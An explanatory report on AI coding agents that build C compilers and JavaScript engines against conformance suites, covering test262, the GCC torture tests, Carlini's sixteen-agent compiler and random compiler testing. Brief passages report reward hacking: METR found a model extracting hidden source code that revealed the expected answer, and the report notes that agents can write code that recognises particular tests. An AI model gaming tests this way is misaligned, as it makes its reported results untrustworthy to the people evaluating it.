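# AI agents building compilers and interpreters against large conformance suites

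## Conformance suites, reference implementations and the agent loop

Coding agents are AI language models that repeatedly read files, write code and run commands without a person approving each step. In 2026, several companies and individual programmers used them to work on C compilers, JavaScript engines and a JavaScript runtime, which usually take skilled people months or years to write. The runs lasted from hours to weeks, and people read little of the resulting code.

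In all of these projects, the agents had something to check their work against. The sixteen agents that wrote a C compiler in two weeks had large collections of C tests. Other agents had the official JavaScript tests, or an older program that did the same job. What we can learn about AI from these projects depends a good deal on that help.

### Compilers, interpreters and engines

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a processor runs. It reads the text, checks it against the language's rules, determines its meaning and emits equivalent instructions, usually after rearranging them to run faster. The worst kind of compiler fault is a miscompilation, which leaves the programmer searching for a bug in correct source code because the compiler reports no error but produces a program that behaves differently from what the source code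 means.

An interpreter runs a program directly, without producing a file of machine instructions. A JavaScript engine, the part of a web browser that runs the code in web pages, combines compilation and interpretation. A parser turns the text into a tree, a second stage turns the tree into bytecode (compact instructions for an imaginary machine), and an interpreter runs the bytecode. The fastest engines also compile the parts that run most often to machine code while the program runs. An engine must also supply the language's built-in library, from arrays to regular expressions, and a garbage collector that reclaims memory the program no longer uses. A JavaScript runtime such as Bun combines an engine with features the language itself lacks, like access to files and the network.

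Standards specify most of what compilers and interpreters must do. The C standard deliberately leaves some cases open, but the great majority of inputs have a right answer, which a machine can compare with a new compiler or interpreter's output.

### Tests that any implementation can take

A conformance suite is a set of tests for any implementation of a language, format or protocol. The programmer Simon Willison has collected examples since 2003 in *12 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*. The purest example is whenwords, a library by Drew Breunig that turns times into phrases like "3 hours ago". Breunig published no code, just a specification, a file of instructions for agents and tests in a plain data format. Users have their own agent write the library in whatever language they need.

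Most software has regression tests instead of a conformance suite. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it, and a team that fixes a bug usually adds a test so that the bug cannot return unnoticed. These tests often call the program's internal functions by name, so they can't be used on another program that lacks those functions. Regression tests that use the program only from outside can also serve as a conformance suite. Bun's developers wrote their tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, although Bun itself was written in Zig. Willison points out that when Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to Rust, the tests could act as a conformance suite for the new version.

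People write conformance suites because several parties implement one standard and their products have to agree. Shape of Code's *Posts Tagged ‘compiler testing’* recounts that in the last century, when there were hundreds of commercial compilers, it made sense for governments to sponsor validation suites and for companies to sell them. Some standards bodies offered a validation service, but it never became commercially viable. Formal validation faded after open-source compilers displaced most of their rivals. The large body of open-source code became a partial substitute, since a compiler that turns most of it into working programs must be getting a lot right.

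Even a minimal suite takes expertise to write. The blog Shape of Code counts 80 clauses in the June 2024 draft of the C standard whose violation a compiler must report, containing at least 300 separate requirements. Writing one test per requirement would take about 50 hours for somebody who knows the standard very well and more than 40 days for somebody slightly less familiar with it. Those tests would check only that a compiler rejects invalid programs. Language models have since reduced this work. In 2024 ChatGPT 4o wrote 242 such tests from 31 of the clauses, and the blog's author spotted no incorrect ones, though the model skipped some requirements. The agents of 2026 mostly used suites that people had already written.

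### Test262

Chrome, Firefox and Safari each have their own JavaScript engine, and a web page should behave the same in all of them. TC39, the committee that writes the JavaScript standard, therefore maintains a shared conformance suite called test262. The name comes from the standard, which is formally called ECMAScript and numbered ECMA-262. The suite began around 2010 with tests contributed by Google and Microsoft. By May 2025, according to TC39's *Test262*, it held over 50,000 test files, which covered most of the algorithms and grammar rules in the standard and its companion documents.

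Test262 keeps growing because a proposed language feature passes through numbered stages and cannot enter Stage 4, the point of final adoption, without tests. Anyone may write them. The tests nearly always fail at first on existing engines, which have yet to add the feature. The expected answers therefore come from people reading the standard, and no existing engine's output is treated as authoritative.

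The guide to running test262 includes this very short example:

```
/*---
negative:
  phase: runtime
  type: ReferenceError
---*/
unresolvable;
```

The comment at the top holds instructions for the test runner. The program is the last line, which refers to a variable that was never defined. JavaScript requires a ReferenceError when that line runs, and an engine passes if it throws exactly that. It fails if it continues silently, throws a different type of error, or rejects the file before running it. A test without the "negative" entry passes if it reaches its end with no uncaught error, so it contains assertions such as `assert.sameValue(1 + 1, 2)`, which throw an error if the two values differ.

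The test262 runner gives each test a fresh global environment so that one test cannot affect the next, and first loads two small helper files, one of which supplies the assertions. By default, it runs every file twice, the second time in strict mode, a more restrictive variant of JavaScript. Pass counts can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two, depending on whether one counts files or runs.

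In an early bug report, TC39's *Test262 harness needs to be extended to support non-eval'ed negative scenarios*, a contributor pointed out that every test of a syntax error had to wrap the faulty code in a call to `eval`, which runs text as code. Most engines handle such text along a different internal path from an ordinary program, so the tests could pass without checking the ordinary path. The contributor proposed moving the expected error out of the code and into metadata, where the "negative" entry now records it.

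Such gaps presumably remain. TC39 aims to cover every observable behaviour in the standard, but it does not consider the coverage complete and acknowledges that the tests may contain errors. The suite also isn't meant to test performance, so an engine can pass every file and still be slow or use too much memory.

### The GCC torture tests

For C, the agents' builders turned to a less official source. GCC, the best-known open-source C compiler, comes with a collection that its developers call the torture tests: small C programs that tend to expose compiler bugs. Developers have added to it since the early 1990s, often after a bug report, and many of the file names are simply dates. Some of the programs only have to compile. Others have to compile, run and finish normally. One of the shorter ones, lightly tidied, goes like this:

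```c
int main(void)
{
  int j = 1081;
  struct { signed int m : 11; } l;
  if ((l.m = j) == j) abort();
  exit(0);
}
```

The field `m` is eleven bits wide and can hold numbers from −1024 to 1023, so 1081 does not fit. In C, the value of an assignment is the value stored in the variable on the left, so the comparison must be false and the program must exit with code 0, which means success. A faulty compiler uses the original value of `j` instead of the stored one, and so compares `j` with itself. The comparison is then true, the program calls `abort`, and the test fails. The exit code alone determines the result, so there is no output to check. GCC's developers run each such program at several optimisation levels, because a compiler may translate it correctly without optimisation but make errors when optimising.

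The torture tests began as GCC's regression tests, but they are C programs, and those that don't use GCC's extensions to the language can be used to test any C compiler.

Building a lot of ordinary software can replace only part of this testing. Michaël Marcozzi and colleagues studied 45 faults that developers had already fixed in LLVM, another major open-source compiler. They built 309 Debian packages, about ten million lines of code, with a version of LLVM that logged each time one of the old faults might have been triggered. According to figures reproduced by Shape of Code, this happened in 3,203 combinations of fault and package, and in 705 of those the fault changed the compiled program. The packages' own tests failed only twice. Many of the differences were probably harmless, but a miscompilation can evidently remain in a program for a long time before that program's tests catch it.

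### An existing program as the judge

In software testing, an oracle is anything that can automatically determine whether an output is correct, such as the expected error in a test262 file or the exit code of a torture test. A reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct for the new one, is an oracle that covers far more cases, because it gives an answer for any input and nobody has to write the answers down beforehand.

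Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and treats any difference in output as a sign of a bug. When Andreas Kling used agents to port part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, from C++ to Rust, he required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The method also works when neither implementation is known to be correct. If two compilers give different results for a valid program whose result is defined by the language standard, at least one of them has a bug. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, has exposed many compiler bugs this way.

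A reference implementation has a drawback that a good suite lacks. Its own bugs count as correct, and a faithful port reproduces them.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A harness, meaning the scripts, prompts, tests and machines around the model, runs the commands that the model writes and feeds the results back. The builds differ in their harnesses, sometimes a lot, but the basic loop is simple:

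1. The agent starts with no memory of earlier work. It reads the state of the repository, which is the project's code together with its recorded history: notes from previous sessions, recent changes, the list of failing tests.
2. It picks a failing test, or a group of them that seem to share a cause.
3. It reads the relevant code, and perhaps the relevant page of the standard, and makes a change.
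4. It reruns the failing test, then a larger part of the suite to catch regressions.
5. If more tests pass and nothing has broken, it commits the change, which records it in the project's history, and updates the notes. If not, it tries again or throws the change away.
6. The session ends and the harness starts a fresh one with the same prompt.

The reason for discarding the session is the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Everything the agent reads or writes takes up space in the window, especially test output, and a week of work overflows it many times. A harness can replace the older text with a summary, but summaries leave things out. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions a typical loss in long sessions, the reason an earlier fix did not work. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained an experimental feature that keeps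 notes from one window to the next and retrieves failed attempts and test results from earlier messages. Plain files in the repository serve much the same purpose more crudely. They remain after a session ends, and a second agent can read them too.

The suite also serves as memory, perhaps the best kind. Each failing test records unfinished work without an agent having to write it down, and this record cannot go out of date. An agent that remembers nothing can run the suite to find out the project's current state.

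The loop's weakness is that the agent gets feedback only on what the tests measure. It can pass more tests by understanding the language better, or by writing code that recognises particular tests and returns the expected output. To find out which happened, researchers use held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works.

### Time horizons and the answer key

The usual measure of AI agents' ability on long tasks is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure, defined as the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the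 agent's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The hours in this measure are the time a human takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, so a two-week run does not imply a two-week horizon. METR also treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

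Current models are nearly beyond what METR's time-horizon tasks can measure. When METR (2026) released its current set in January, 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested on METR's standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the three resulting time horizons: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)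 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models still did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Success at week-long builds may not carry over to week-long work that lacks a conformance suite. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reports evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its own researchers do. These findings can both be true if a good suite divides a long task into thousands of short ones, each with its own pass or fail result. METR uses "long task" to mean something different, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone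 who knows what has already failed. Building a compiler involves some of both kinds of work. Each failing test is a small problem with a clear answer, but even the thousandth fix has to fit a design that the agent chose near the start, and no single test checks whether that design was a good one.

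## A C compiler built in two weeks by sixteen agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has asked successive models in the company's Claude 4 series to write a C compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes the results with Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks and wrote a compiler that can build the Linux kernel.

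### The brief, the loop and the locks

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler written from scratch in Rust, with no outside libraries. It had to be compatible with GCC, compile the Linux kernel and be designed to support several kinds of processor. He also specified a few design details, such as translating C into an intermediate form called SSA (static single assignment), in which each variable gets a value only once. The statements `x = 1; x = x + 2;` become `x1 = 1; x2 = x1 + 2;`, so an optimiser can easily determine which value each use of a variable refers to. Carlini left the agents to work out how to build the compiler, without internet access.

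The loop is a shell script of a few lines that endlessly restarts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same prompt. The prompt contains the goal and instructions to break it into small pieces, keep track of the work, decide what to do next and carry on until the compiler is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every copy of the shell.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a Docker container, an isolated environment, and shared its changes through a common repository in git, a version control tool. To claim a task, an agent added a lock file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to the repository's `current_tasks` folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git rejected the slower one's change because its copy was out of date. That agent then fetched the newer version, found the lock file and picked another task. After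 finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock file. The changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves.

No agent assigned work to the others, and the agents could communicate only through the repository. An agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. When stuck on a bug, it often kept a running document of failed approaches for the next agent.

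Carlini gave some agents special jobs. Language models tend to reimplement functions that a project already has, so one agent looked for duplicates and merged them. A second made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the programs it produced. A fourth criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might and restructured the code accordingly, and a fifth maintained the documentation.

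### Tests written for a model to read

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He argues that the tests have to be nearly perfect because the agents will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. He looked for good compiler test suites and wrote build scripts and checks for open-source packages. He then watched for mistakes the agents kept making and designed new tests to catch them.

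The format of the test output also mattered. The harness was supposed to print a few lines at most, to save room in the context window, and put the details in log files. Each failure went on a single line with the word ERROR and the reason, something like `ERROR 20010604-1.c: exit code 134`, so an agent could find the failures with `grep`, which prints only lines containing a given text. Carlini also recommends computing totals in advance so that the agents don't have to. He told the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's current state for later sessions.

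Language models are also poor at noticing how much time has passed. Carlini found that an agent left alone would spend hours running tests and make no progress, so his harness had a fast mode, on by default, that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

Each agent always ran the same sample of tests, but the sample differed from agent to agent. Suppose a compiler passes 90% of a large suite. If an agent ran a different random hundred tests each time, the number of passes would typically vary between about 87 and 93 even if the code didn't change, so a drop of three would be weak evidence of a regression. With a fixed hundred, a drop of three means that at least three tests that used to pass now fail.

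An agent that runs only a 1% or 10% sample of the tests misses most regressions. If the samples are independent, sixteen agents together cover about 81% of the tests with 10% samples, but only about 15% with 1% samples. Catching the remaining regressions presumably required full runs or new samples in later sessions.

Near the end of the project, new features began to break existing ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which runs tests automatically on each submitted change, and stricter enforcement so that agents could no longer add code that broke what already worked.

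### Sixteen agents, one bug

The sixteen agents were easy to keep busy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could choose a different test. When the pass rate reached 99%, each agent moved on to a different small open-source project, such as the SQLite database, the Lua interpreter or the MQuickJS JavaScript engine. The agents got stuck when they next tried the Linux kernel.

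The kernel has thousands of source files, but testing the compiler on it was a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the other agents' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC as an oracle. This works because a C compiler translates each source file separately into an object file, and a linker then joins the object files. Object files from two different compilers can go into the same kernel if both compilers follow the same conventions for calling functions and arranging data in memory. Carlini's new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the harness could narrow down the source of the failure by switching some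 of those files to GCC and trying again.

As an invented example, suppose the kernel has 2,048 files and the new compiler gets exactly one of them wrong. The first build compiles files 1 to 1,024 with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel fails, the bad file is among the first 1,024, and if it works, the bad file is among the rest. Each build halves the number of candidates, so 11 builds are enough to find the file (2^11 = 2,048). Trying the files one at a time could take more than 2,000 builds.

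Programmers already knew this kind of search, which they often use to find the change in a project's history that introduced a bug. *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes* (2024) describes a tool by Russ Cox, Keith Randall and David Chase that searches the code of a program instead of its history by switching new code on for some parts of the program and off for others.

Choosing the files at random let the agents work in parallel again. If 40 of the 2,048 files are bad and each agent draws its own random 128 for the new compiler, an average draw contains two or three bad files, and seven halvings lead to one of them. Any two agents will end up at the same file only about once in 40 times, so most of the sixteen have their own problem to work on. Some may still be chasing the same bug, since one bug can spoil many files, but this is much less likely than before.

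Halving fails when two files cause trouble only in combination. The kernel gives each task a small, fixed amount of memory, called the stack, for the functions it is running. Suppose the new compiler's code uses too much stack in both file A and file B. If the new compiler handles only one of these files, there is still enough room. If it handles both, a function in A that calls one in B runs out of stack, and the kernel crashes. When A is in the first half of the files and B is in the second, the kernel works if the new compiler handles either half alone, so halving finds no bad file even though the kernel crashes when the new compiler handles all of them.

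Carlini reports that such pairs did turn up after the agents had dealt with the individual files, and that finding them required delta debugging, a family of methods for reducing a failure to the smallest set of causes. One version keeps the whole first half of the files on the new compiler while it repeatedly halves the second. The failure then depends only on where B is, so ten more builds find it. Next, it keeps B on the new compiler and halves the first half, which finds A in another ten. Including the two builds that showed each half working alone, the search takes 22 builds to find one pair among about two million.

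Booting the kernel tests the compiler less thoroughly than it may seem to, because it runs only part of the kernel's code. A badly compiled driver for a device that the test machine doesn't have would cause no visible failure.

The idea of using GCC this way came from Carlini. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests, set up continuous integration when agents broke each other's work, and find a way around the bug that stopped all sixteen. I think that description is fair, and Carlini's own account supports it. The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini reorganised the problem when they got stuck on the kernel.

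### What $20,000 bought

Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and produced 140 million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This cost just under $20,000. An average session used about a million input tokens, produced 70,000 output tokens and cost $10. Carlini considered the total extremely expensive compared with even the most expensive Claude subscription, but a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. The $20,000 does not include his own work on the harness.

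The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust, so the agents produced about 1,400 tokens per line. If a line of Rust takes about ten tokens, less than 1% of their output ended up as finished code. The rest must have been reasoning, commands, notes and code they later replaced.

The compiler can build a copy of Linux 6.9 that starts up on x86 processors (found in most PCs), ARM processors (found in most phones) and the newer RISC-V processors. It also compiles the PostgreSQL database, the video software FFmpeg, and QEMU, which imitates one computer on another. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture tests. It can also compile and run the 1993 game Doom, a traditional test among programmers.

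In a Hacker News comment on the kernel result, one engineer recalled spending nearly a decade at Google getting Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, to build Linux. After a successful build, he wrote, the kernel has to boot, and the generated code has to be correct and fast. He accepted that the new compiler's kernel boots, but said that correctness is still unsettled even for production compilers. The agents had an easier start than he did, since two compilers could already build the kernel by 2026.

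Some people compared the two weeks with the 37 years that human engineers have spent on GCC. According to InfoQ, Steve Sinofsky, known for his work at Microsoft, objected that GCC fully worked for the C of 1987 and that its developers spent the following decades adapting it to new processors, libraries and versions of the language.

A more serious objection, raised by critics quoted by InfoQ, is that Claude had learned from the kind of code it was asked to produce. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but in the software industry the term usually means that the people writing the new program have never seen the old one's code. *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports that a search for a selection of the compiler's comments found no matches. This is some evidence against simple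 copying, but little evidence against copied structure or ideas, and a model trained on several compilers can surely write another more easily. The result is therefore better evidence of how well agents build a kind of program that the training data covers thoroughly than of how well they would build an unfamiliar one.

### Where it stopped

The agents' compiler can compile the Linux kernel without help for ARM and RISC-V, but for x86 it calls GCC to compile one small part, which Carlini describes as cheating. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and this part of Linux has to run in that mode before the rest of the kernel starts. The agents' compiler can produce correct code for it by adding prefix bytes to the instructions, but the result takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The agents never managed to write a code generator that stayed within the limit.

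The assembler and linker were also unfinished when Carlini wrote. An assembler turns a compiler's written instructions into the binary form that the processor runs, and a linker joins the pieces. The agents had started on both late in the project, both still had bugs, and Carlini's demonstration video used GCC's versions. By 8 February, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) listed an assembler and a linker among the compiler's own components.

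With all optimisations on, the agents' compiler generates less efficient code than GCC does with all of them off, even though the brief asked for an optimising compiler and an agent was assigned to this problem. The test suites do not measure the speed of compiled programs. Carlini also reports that the compiler fails on some projects and is not yet a drop-in replacement for an established one. He rates the compiler's Rust code as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Within days, other people were finding more faults.

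Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 can do. He may be right, but the harness could also have contributed. It had no process for managing high-level goals, and each agent chose its own next problem. This approach works well for fixing many small, separate failures, but much less well for making a change that affects the whole compiler. With only one run, we cannot tell how much of the trouble came from the model and how much from the way its work was organised.

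### The same task with earlier models

Carlini's earlier attempts show how quickly the models were improving. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini gives no scores or budgets for the earlier attempts, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model rather than from better tests and a better harness.

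The middle step is the most informative because it shows that a compiler could pass large test suites and still fail on every large program it tried to compile. A large project combines thousands of features that the torture tests check only a few at a time. It also uses extensions that no standard describes, and a single error anywhere can stop the build. Even a very good pass rate therefore leaves a lot of work to do on a C compiler, and Carlini needed real software, and eventually GCC, to find the remaining faults.

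### Later compilers

No one seems to have published a rerun of Carlini's exact brief with a newer Claude model. The closest work is *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026), in which Huang, Liang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University had agents write a C compiler in Rust, again starting without any compiler code. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, and forbade the agents to translate or link to the source code of Clang or LLVM.

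| | Carlini | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Duration | two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Agent sessions | nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Token cost | just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Lines of Rust | about 100,000 | 219,676, with comments and blank lines |
| Processors | x86, ARM, RISC-V | x86 (32-bit and 64-bit) |
| Real software used as a test | Linux, PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and others | SQLite, LZ4 |

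The second compiler cost about 450 times less, but its task was much easier. Its external tests were two collections of C programs, the SQLite database, the small compression library LZ4, and random programs from Csmith. They did not include the kernel, which caused Carlini's agents the most trouble.

Huang and colleagues also organised their agents in a hierarchy, whereas Carlini had no coordinator. Manager agents divided the work by folder, wrote down what each part of the compiler had to provide to the others, and passed the tasks to agents below them, which could delegate further. A change entered the project only after the agent that had assigned it reviewed the tests and accepted the change.

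Their record of one set of tests shows that repairs lasted. Csmith generated 100 random programs, which the agents compiled with both their own compiler and Clang. At first 61 passed, 29 failed to compile, 6 were miscompiled, and 4 timed out under both compilers. After repairs 93 passed, and the other 7 timed out under both compilers, so they provided no evidence about the new one. All 93 still passed in a later version. This is some evidence that agents can keep repairing a compiler of this size without constantly breaking it, though 100 random programs are a small sample, and the two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the hierarchy.

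The same researchers also had a problem with their tests in a separate project, in which agents using the model GLM 5.2 built a compiler and DeepSeek's model then continued developing it. In an early run of 1,870 tests, there were 275 failures in which a compiled program appeared to misbehave when it ran. The test script caused 190 of these by mishandling a marker at the end of the expected output. An agent that trusted the script would have spent most of its effort on bugs that did not exist, as Carlini had warned. DeepSeek's branch eventually passed every test on its list, but documented exclusions had by then reduced the list to 1,820 tests, and some of the exclusions were for features the compiler did not support, which makes the perfect score slightly less meaningful.

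Two other compiler projects from autumn 2026 were ports, so their agents had a complete program to follow. According to the newsletter *Self-Improvement*, Theo Browne of Ping Labs had Claude Opus 5.5 port the TypeScript compiler and its accompanying tools to Rust. A working version took two weeks and about $24,000, close to the figures for Carlini's compiler, but the finished port has 1.3 million lines and passes all 181,711 of the tests ported with it. Browne never read the code. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex had taken several months, cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84% compatibility. Claude threw away Codex's code and started again.

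The other port began with CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that it translates programs correctly. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents moved it in six weeks to Lean, a language in which a computer can check such proofs. The paper also examined how people directed the work. At one point, an agent recommended patching the prototype of the register allocator, which decides which values the processor keeps in its small set of fast storage slots. The person in charge proposed copying CompCert's approach instead, and the agent worked out the algorithm and built it. The paper counts this as the only confirmed case in which a human overrode an agent's recommendation. It does not claim that the new approach was necessary or better, but it notes that even a rare instruction of this kind can have large consequences.

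## What outside testers found in the C compiler

Anthropic published the compiler's source code with its full history, so anyone could test it. One user tried it on random programs from two generators, 101 from Csmith and 101 from YARPGen. According to John Regehr (2026), whose research group produced both generators, the compiler miscompiled 14 of the Csmith programs and 5 of the YARPGen programs.

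That figure is compatible with a 99% pass rate on the GCC torture tests, although it looks bad by comparison. The torture tests are short, and the agents had two weeks to work on them, whereas the random programs were new and much longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a compiler gets one operation in 10,000 wrong, a test with 20 operations will fail about 0.2% of the time and a program with 1,500 will fail about 14% of the time. A pass rate measures how often a compiler's bugs affect programs like those in the suite. It is a poor guide to how many bugs there are, or how often they affect other programs.

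### Random programs with one right answer

Generating useful random C programs is hard because many actions in C, such as reading a variable before giving it a value, have undefined results. If a program does any of these, the standard allows any output, so two correct compilers can produce different output. Yang, Chen and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 version of the standard, and another 52 cases where a compiler may choose between several behaviours (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

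Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding all of these. Csmith builds a program from the top down. At each point it randomly picks a construct, such as a loop, an assignment or a function call, and picks again if that construct isn't allowed there. It tracks what each pointer might point to and discards any new code that fails a safety check. For arithmetic that might overflow, it uses small wrapper functions that check the numbers first.

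The finished program combines the final values of its global variables into a single number, a checksum, and prints it. Csmith doesn't provide the correct checksum, so testers use differential testing, which means compiling the same program with several compilers and comparing the results. If two of three compilers produce the same checksum and the third produces a different one, the third is probably wrong.

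*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a newer generator designed to avoid Csmith's wrappers, which can hide the patterns that an optimiser looks for. YARPGen writes programs without loops and computes the value of every variable as it goes. If it has written `x + y` and both variables hold 2,000,000,000, the sum is too large for an ordinary signed integer, so YARPGen changes the plus to a minus. Tracking the values also lets it predict what the program should print, so a single compiler's output is enough to reveal a miscompilation.

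### Shrinking a failure

Large random programs that print the wrong number are little help in fixing a compiler, so Regehr used C-Vise to shrink them automatically. C-Vise removes or simplifies a piece of the program and checks whether the compiler still gets the result wrong. If the result is still wrong, it keeps the smaller program; otherwise, it restores the piece. It repeats this until it can't reduce the program further. Carlini's harness searched for bad kernel files in a similar way, but C-Vise works inside a single program.

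Differential testing suits this process better than a stored expected output does, because removing a line often changes what the program should print. The stored output would then need updating, whereas a second compiler produces the new output. The main danger is that a removal introduces undefined behaviour, for example by deleting the line that gives a variable its value. The compilers may then disagree even though neither has a bug.

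Regehr gives an example of a program that the agents' compiler got wrong. This simplified version does the same calculation but leaves out a function that the original passes the result through:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

unsigned a = 3357492005;

int main(void)
{
  int quotient = a / (long)3;
  unsigned long long result = quotient;
  printf("%llu\n", result);
}
```

The variable `a` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to about 4.29 billion. The 3 is a `long`, a signed 64-bit integer, so C converts `a` to a `long` before dividing. The conversion doesn't change its value. C discards the remainder when it divides 3357492005 by 3, so the program should print 1119164001.

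If a compiler reads the 32 bits of `a` as a signed number, their value is 3357492005 − 2^32, or −937475291, and dividing by 3 gives −312491763. The program prints `result` as an unsigned 64-bit number, so the output would be 2^64 − 312491763, or 18446744073397059853. This calculation only illustrates a sign error, because Regehr doesn't give the number that the faulty compiler printed.

### Eleven repairs

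Regehr gave each reduced program to OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to repair the compiler and add a regression test. Codex could use GCC and LLVM as references but got no other guidance. It went badly wrong once, on a reduced program that contained undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that work.

After 11 repairs, Regehr ran about 200,000 YARPGen tests overnight and then about 200,000 Csmith tests, and found no miscompilations. With no failures in 200,000 tests, the true failure rate on programs from either generator is very likely below 1 in 60,000. The first user's failure rates were 1 in 20 with YARPGen and 1 in 7 with Csmith.

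I find the Csmith result more impressive than the YARPGen one. Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, so the Csmith programs were in effect held-out tests. Livinskii and colleagues observe that when one generator stops finding bugs in a compiler, a different one can usually still find plenty, because each misses bugs that others catch, but Csmith found none in this compiler.

Codex's summaries of the bugs are technical, but several of the mistakes are simple:

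- The compiler had a shortcut for dividing numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer. It also used the shortcut for unsigned 32-bit numbers, which can be about twice as large. This may well be the bug in the example above.
- In C, `-8u` means minus eight as an unsigned number, which wraps around to 4294967288. The compiler could treat it as an ordinary −8.
- When working out in advance which way a branch would go, the compiler ignored conversions to smaller types. Cutting 256 down to eight bits leaves 0, which counts as false in C, but the compiler would still use 256, which counts as true.
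- To save instructions, the compiler merged a comparison with a later branch that depended on it. It could do this even if the program had loaded an unrelated value in between, and the branch then depended on the wrong value.

Going by the summaries, all but the last of the 11 bugs involve the size or sign of integers.

### Nearly correct, with beginner's bugs

After 11 changes by Codex, the compiler looked correct on the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr had half expected Codex to patch it clumsily and make it more chaotic. He stresses that the result was not inevitable, because agents working towards a fixed set of tests could have built a compiler so specialised for those tests that a modest number of repairs would not make it work on C in general.

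Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, found a similar pattern in Axon, another compiler that Claude wrote, but under human supervision. Its development had relied on a small set of benchmarks. Axon includes a mathematical model of the processor, and its proofs of correctness depend on that model. Rinard generated 8,200 short random sequences of instructions and compared the model's results with those of a real processor. In 82% of cases, the results differed or something else went wrong. An agent then made five repairs for about $19, and 4,600 new sequences revealed no defect. One of the bugs was in the code that writes out instructions. For certain instructions, it always named the same register, regardless of which register the program needed. A few bugs like this can make most of the tests fail, so even a very high failure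 rate doesn't show that the whole design is fitted to the benchmarks.

Regehr is much harsher about the kind of bugs he found. Most are what one would expect from someone who wrote a C compiler without reading the standard closely, and he says a serious compiler would not contain them. In mature compilers, random testing mostly finds bugs in the optimiser, where the reasoning is far more complicated. He thinks people who work on mature compilers wouldn't find this one useful even as a prototype.

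Mature compilers fail random tests too. In three years of using Csmith, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested miscompiled some valid program. More recently, SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* described about 80 programs that ptxas, Nvidia's assembler for its graphics processors, miscompiles. The testers found them in less than two weeks with help from Codex and Claude.

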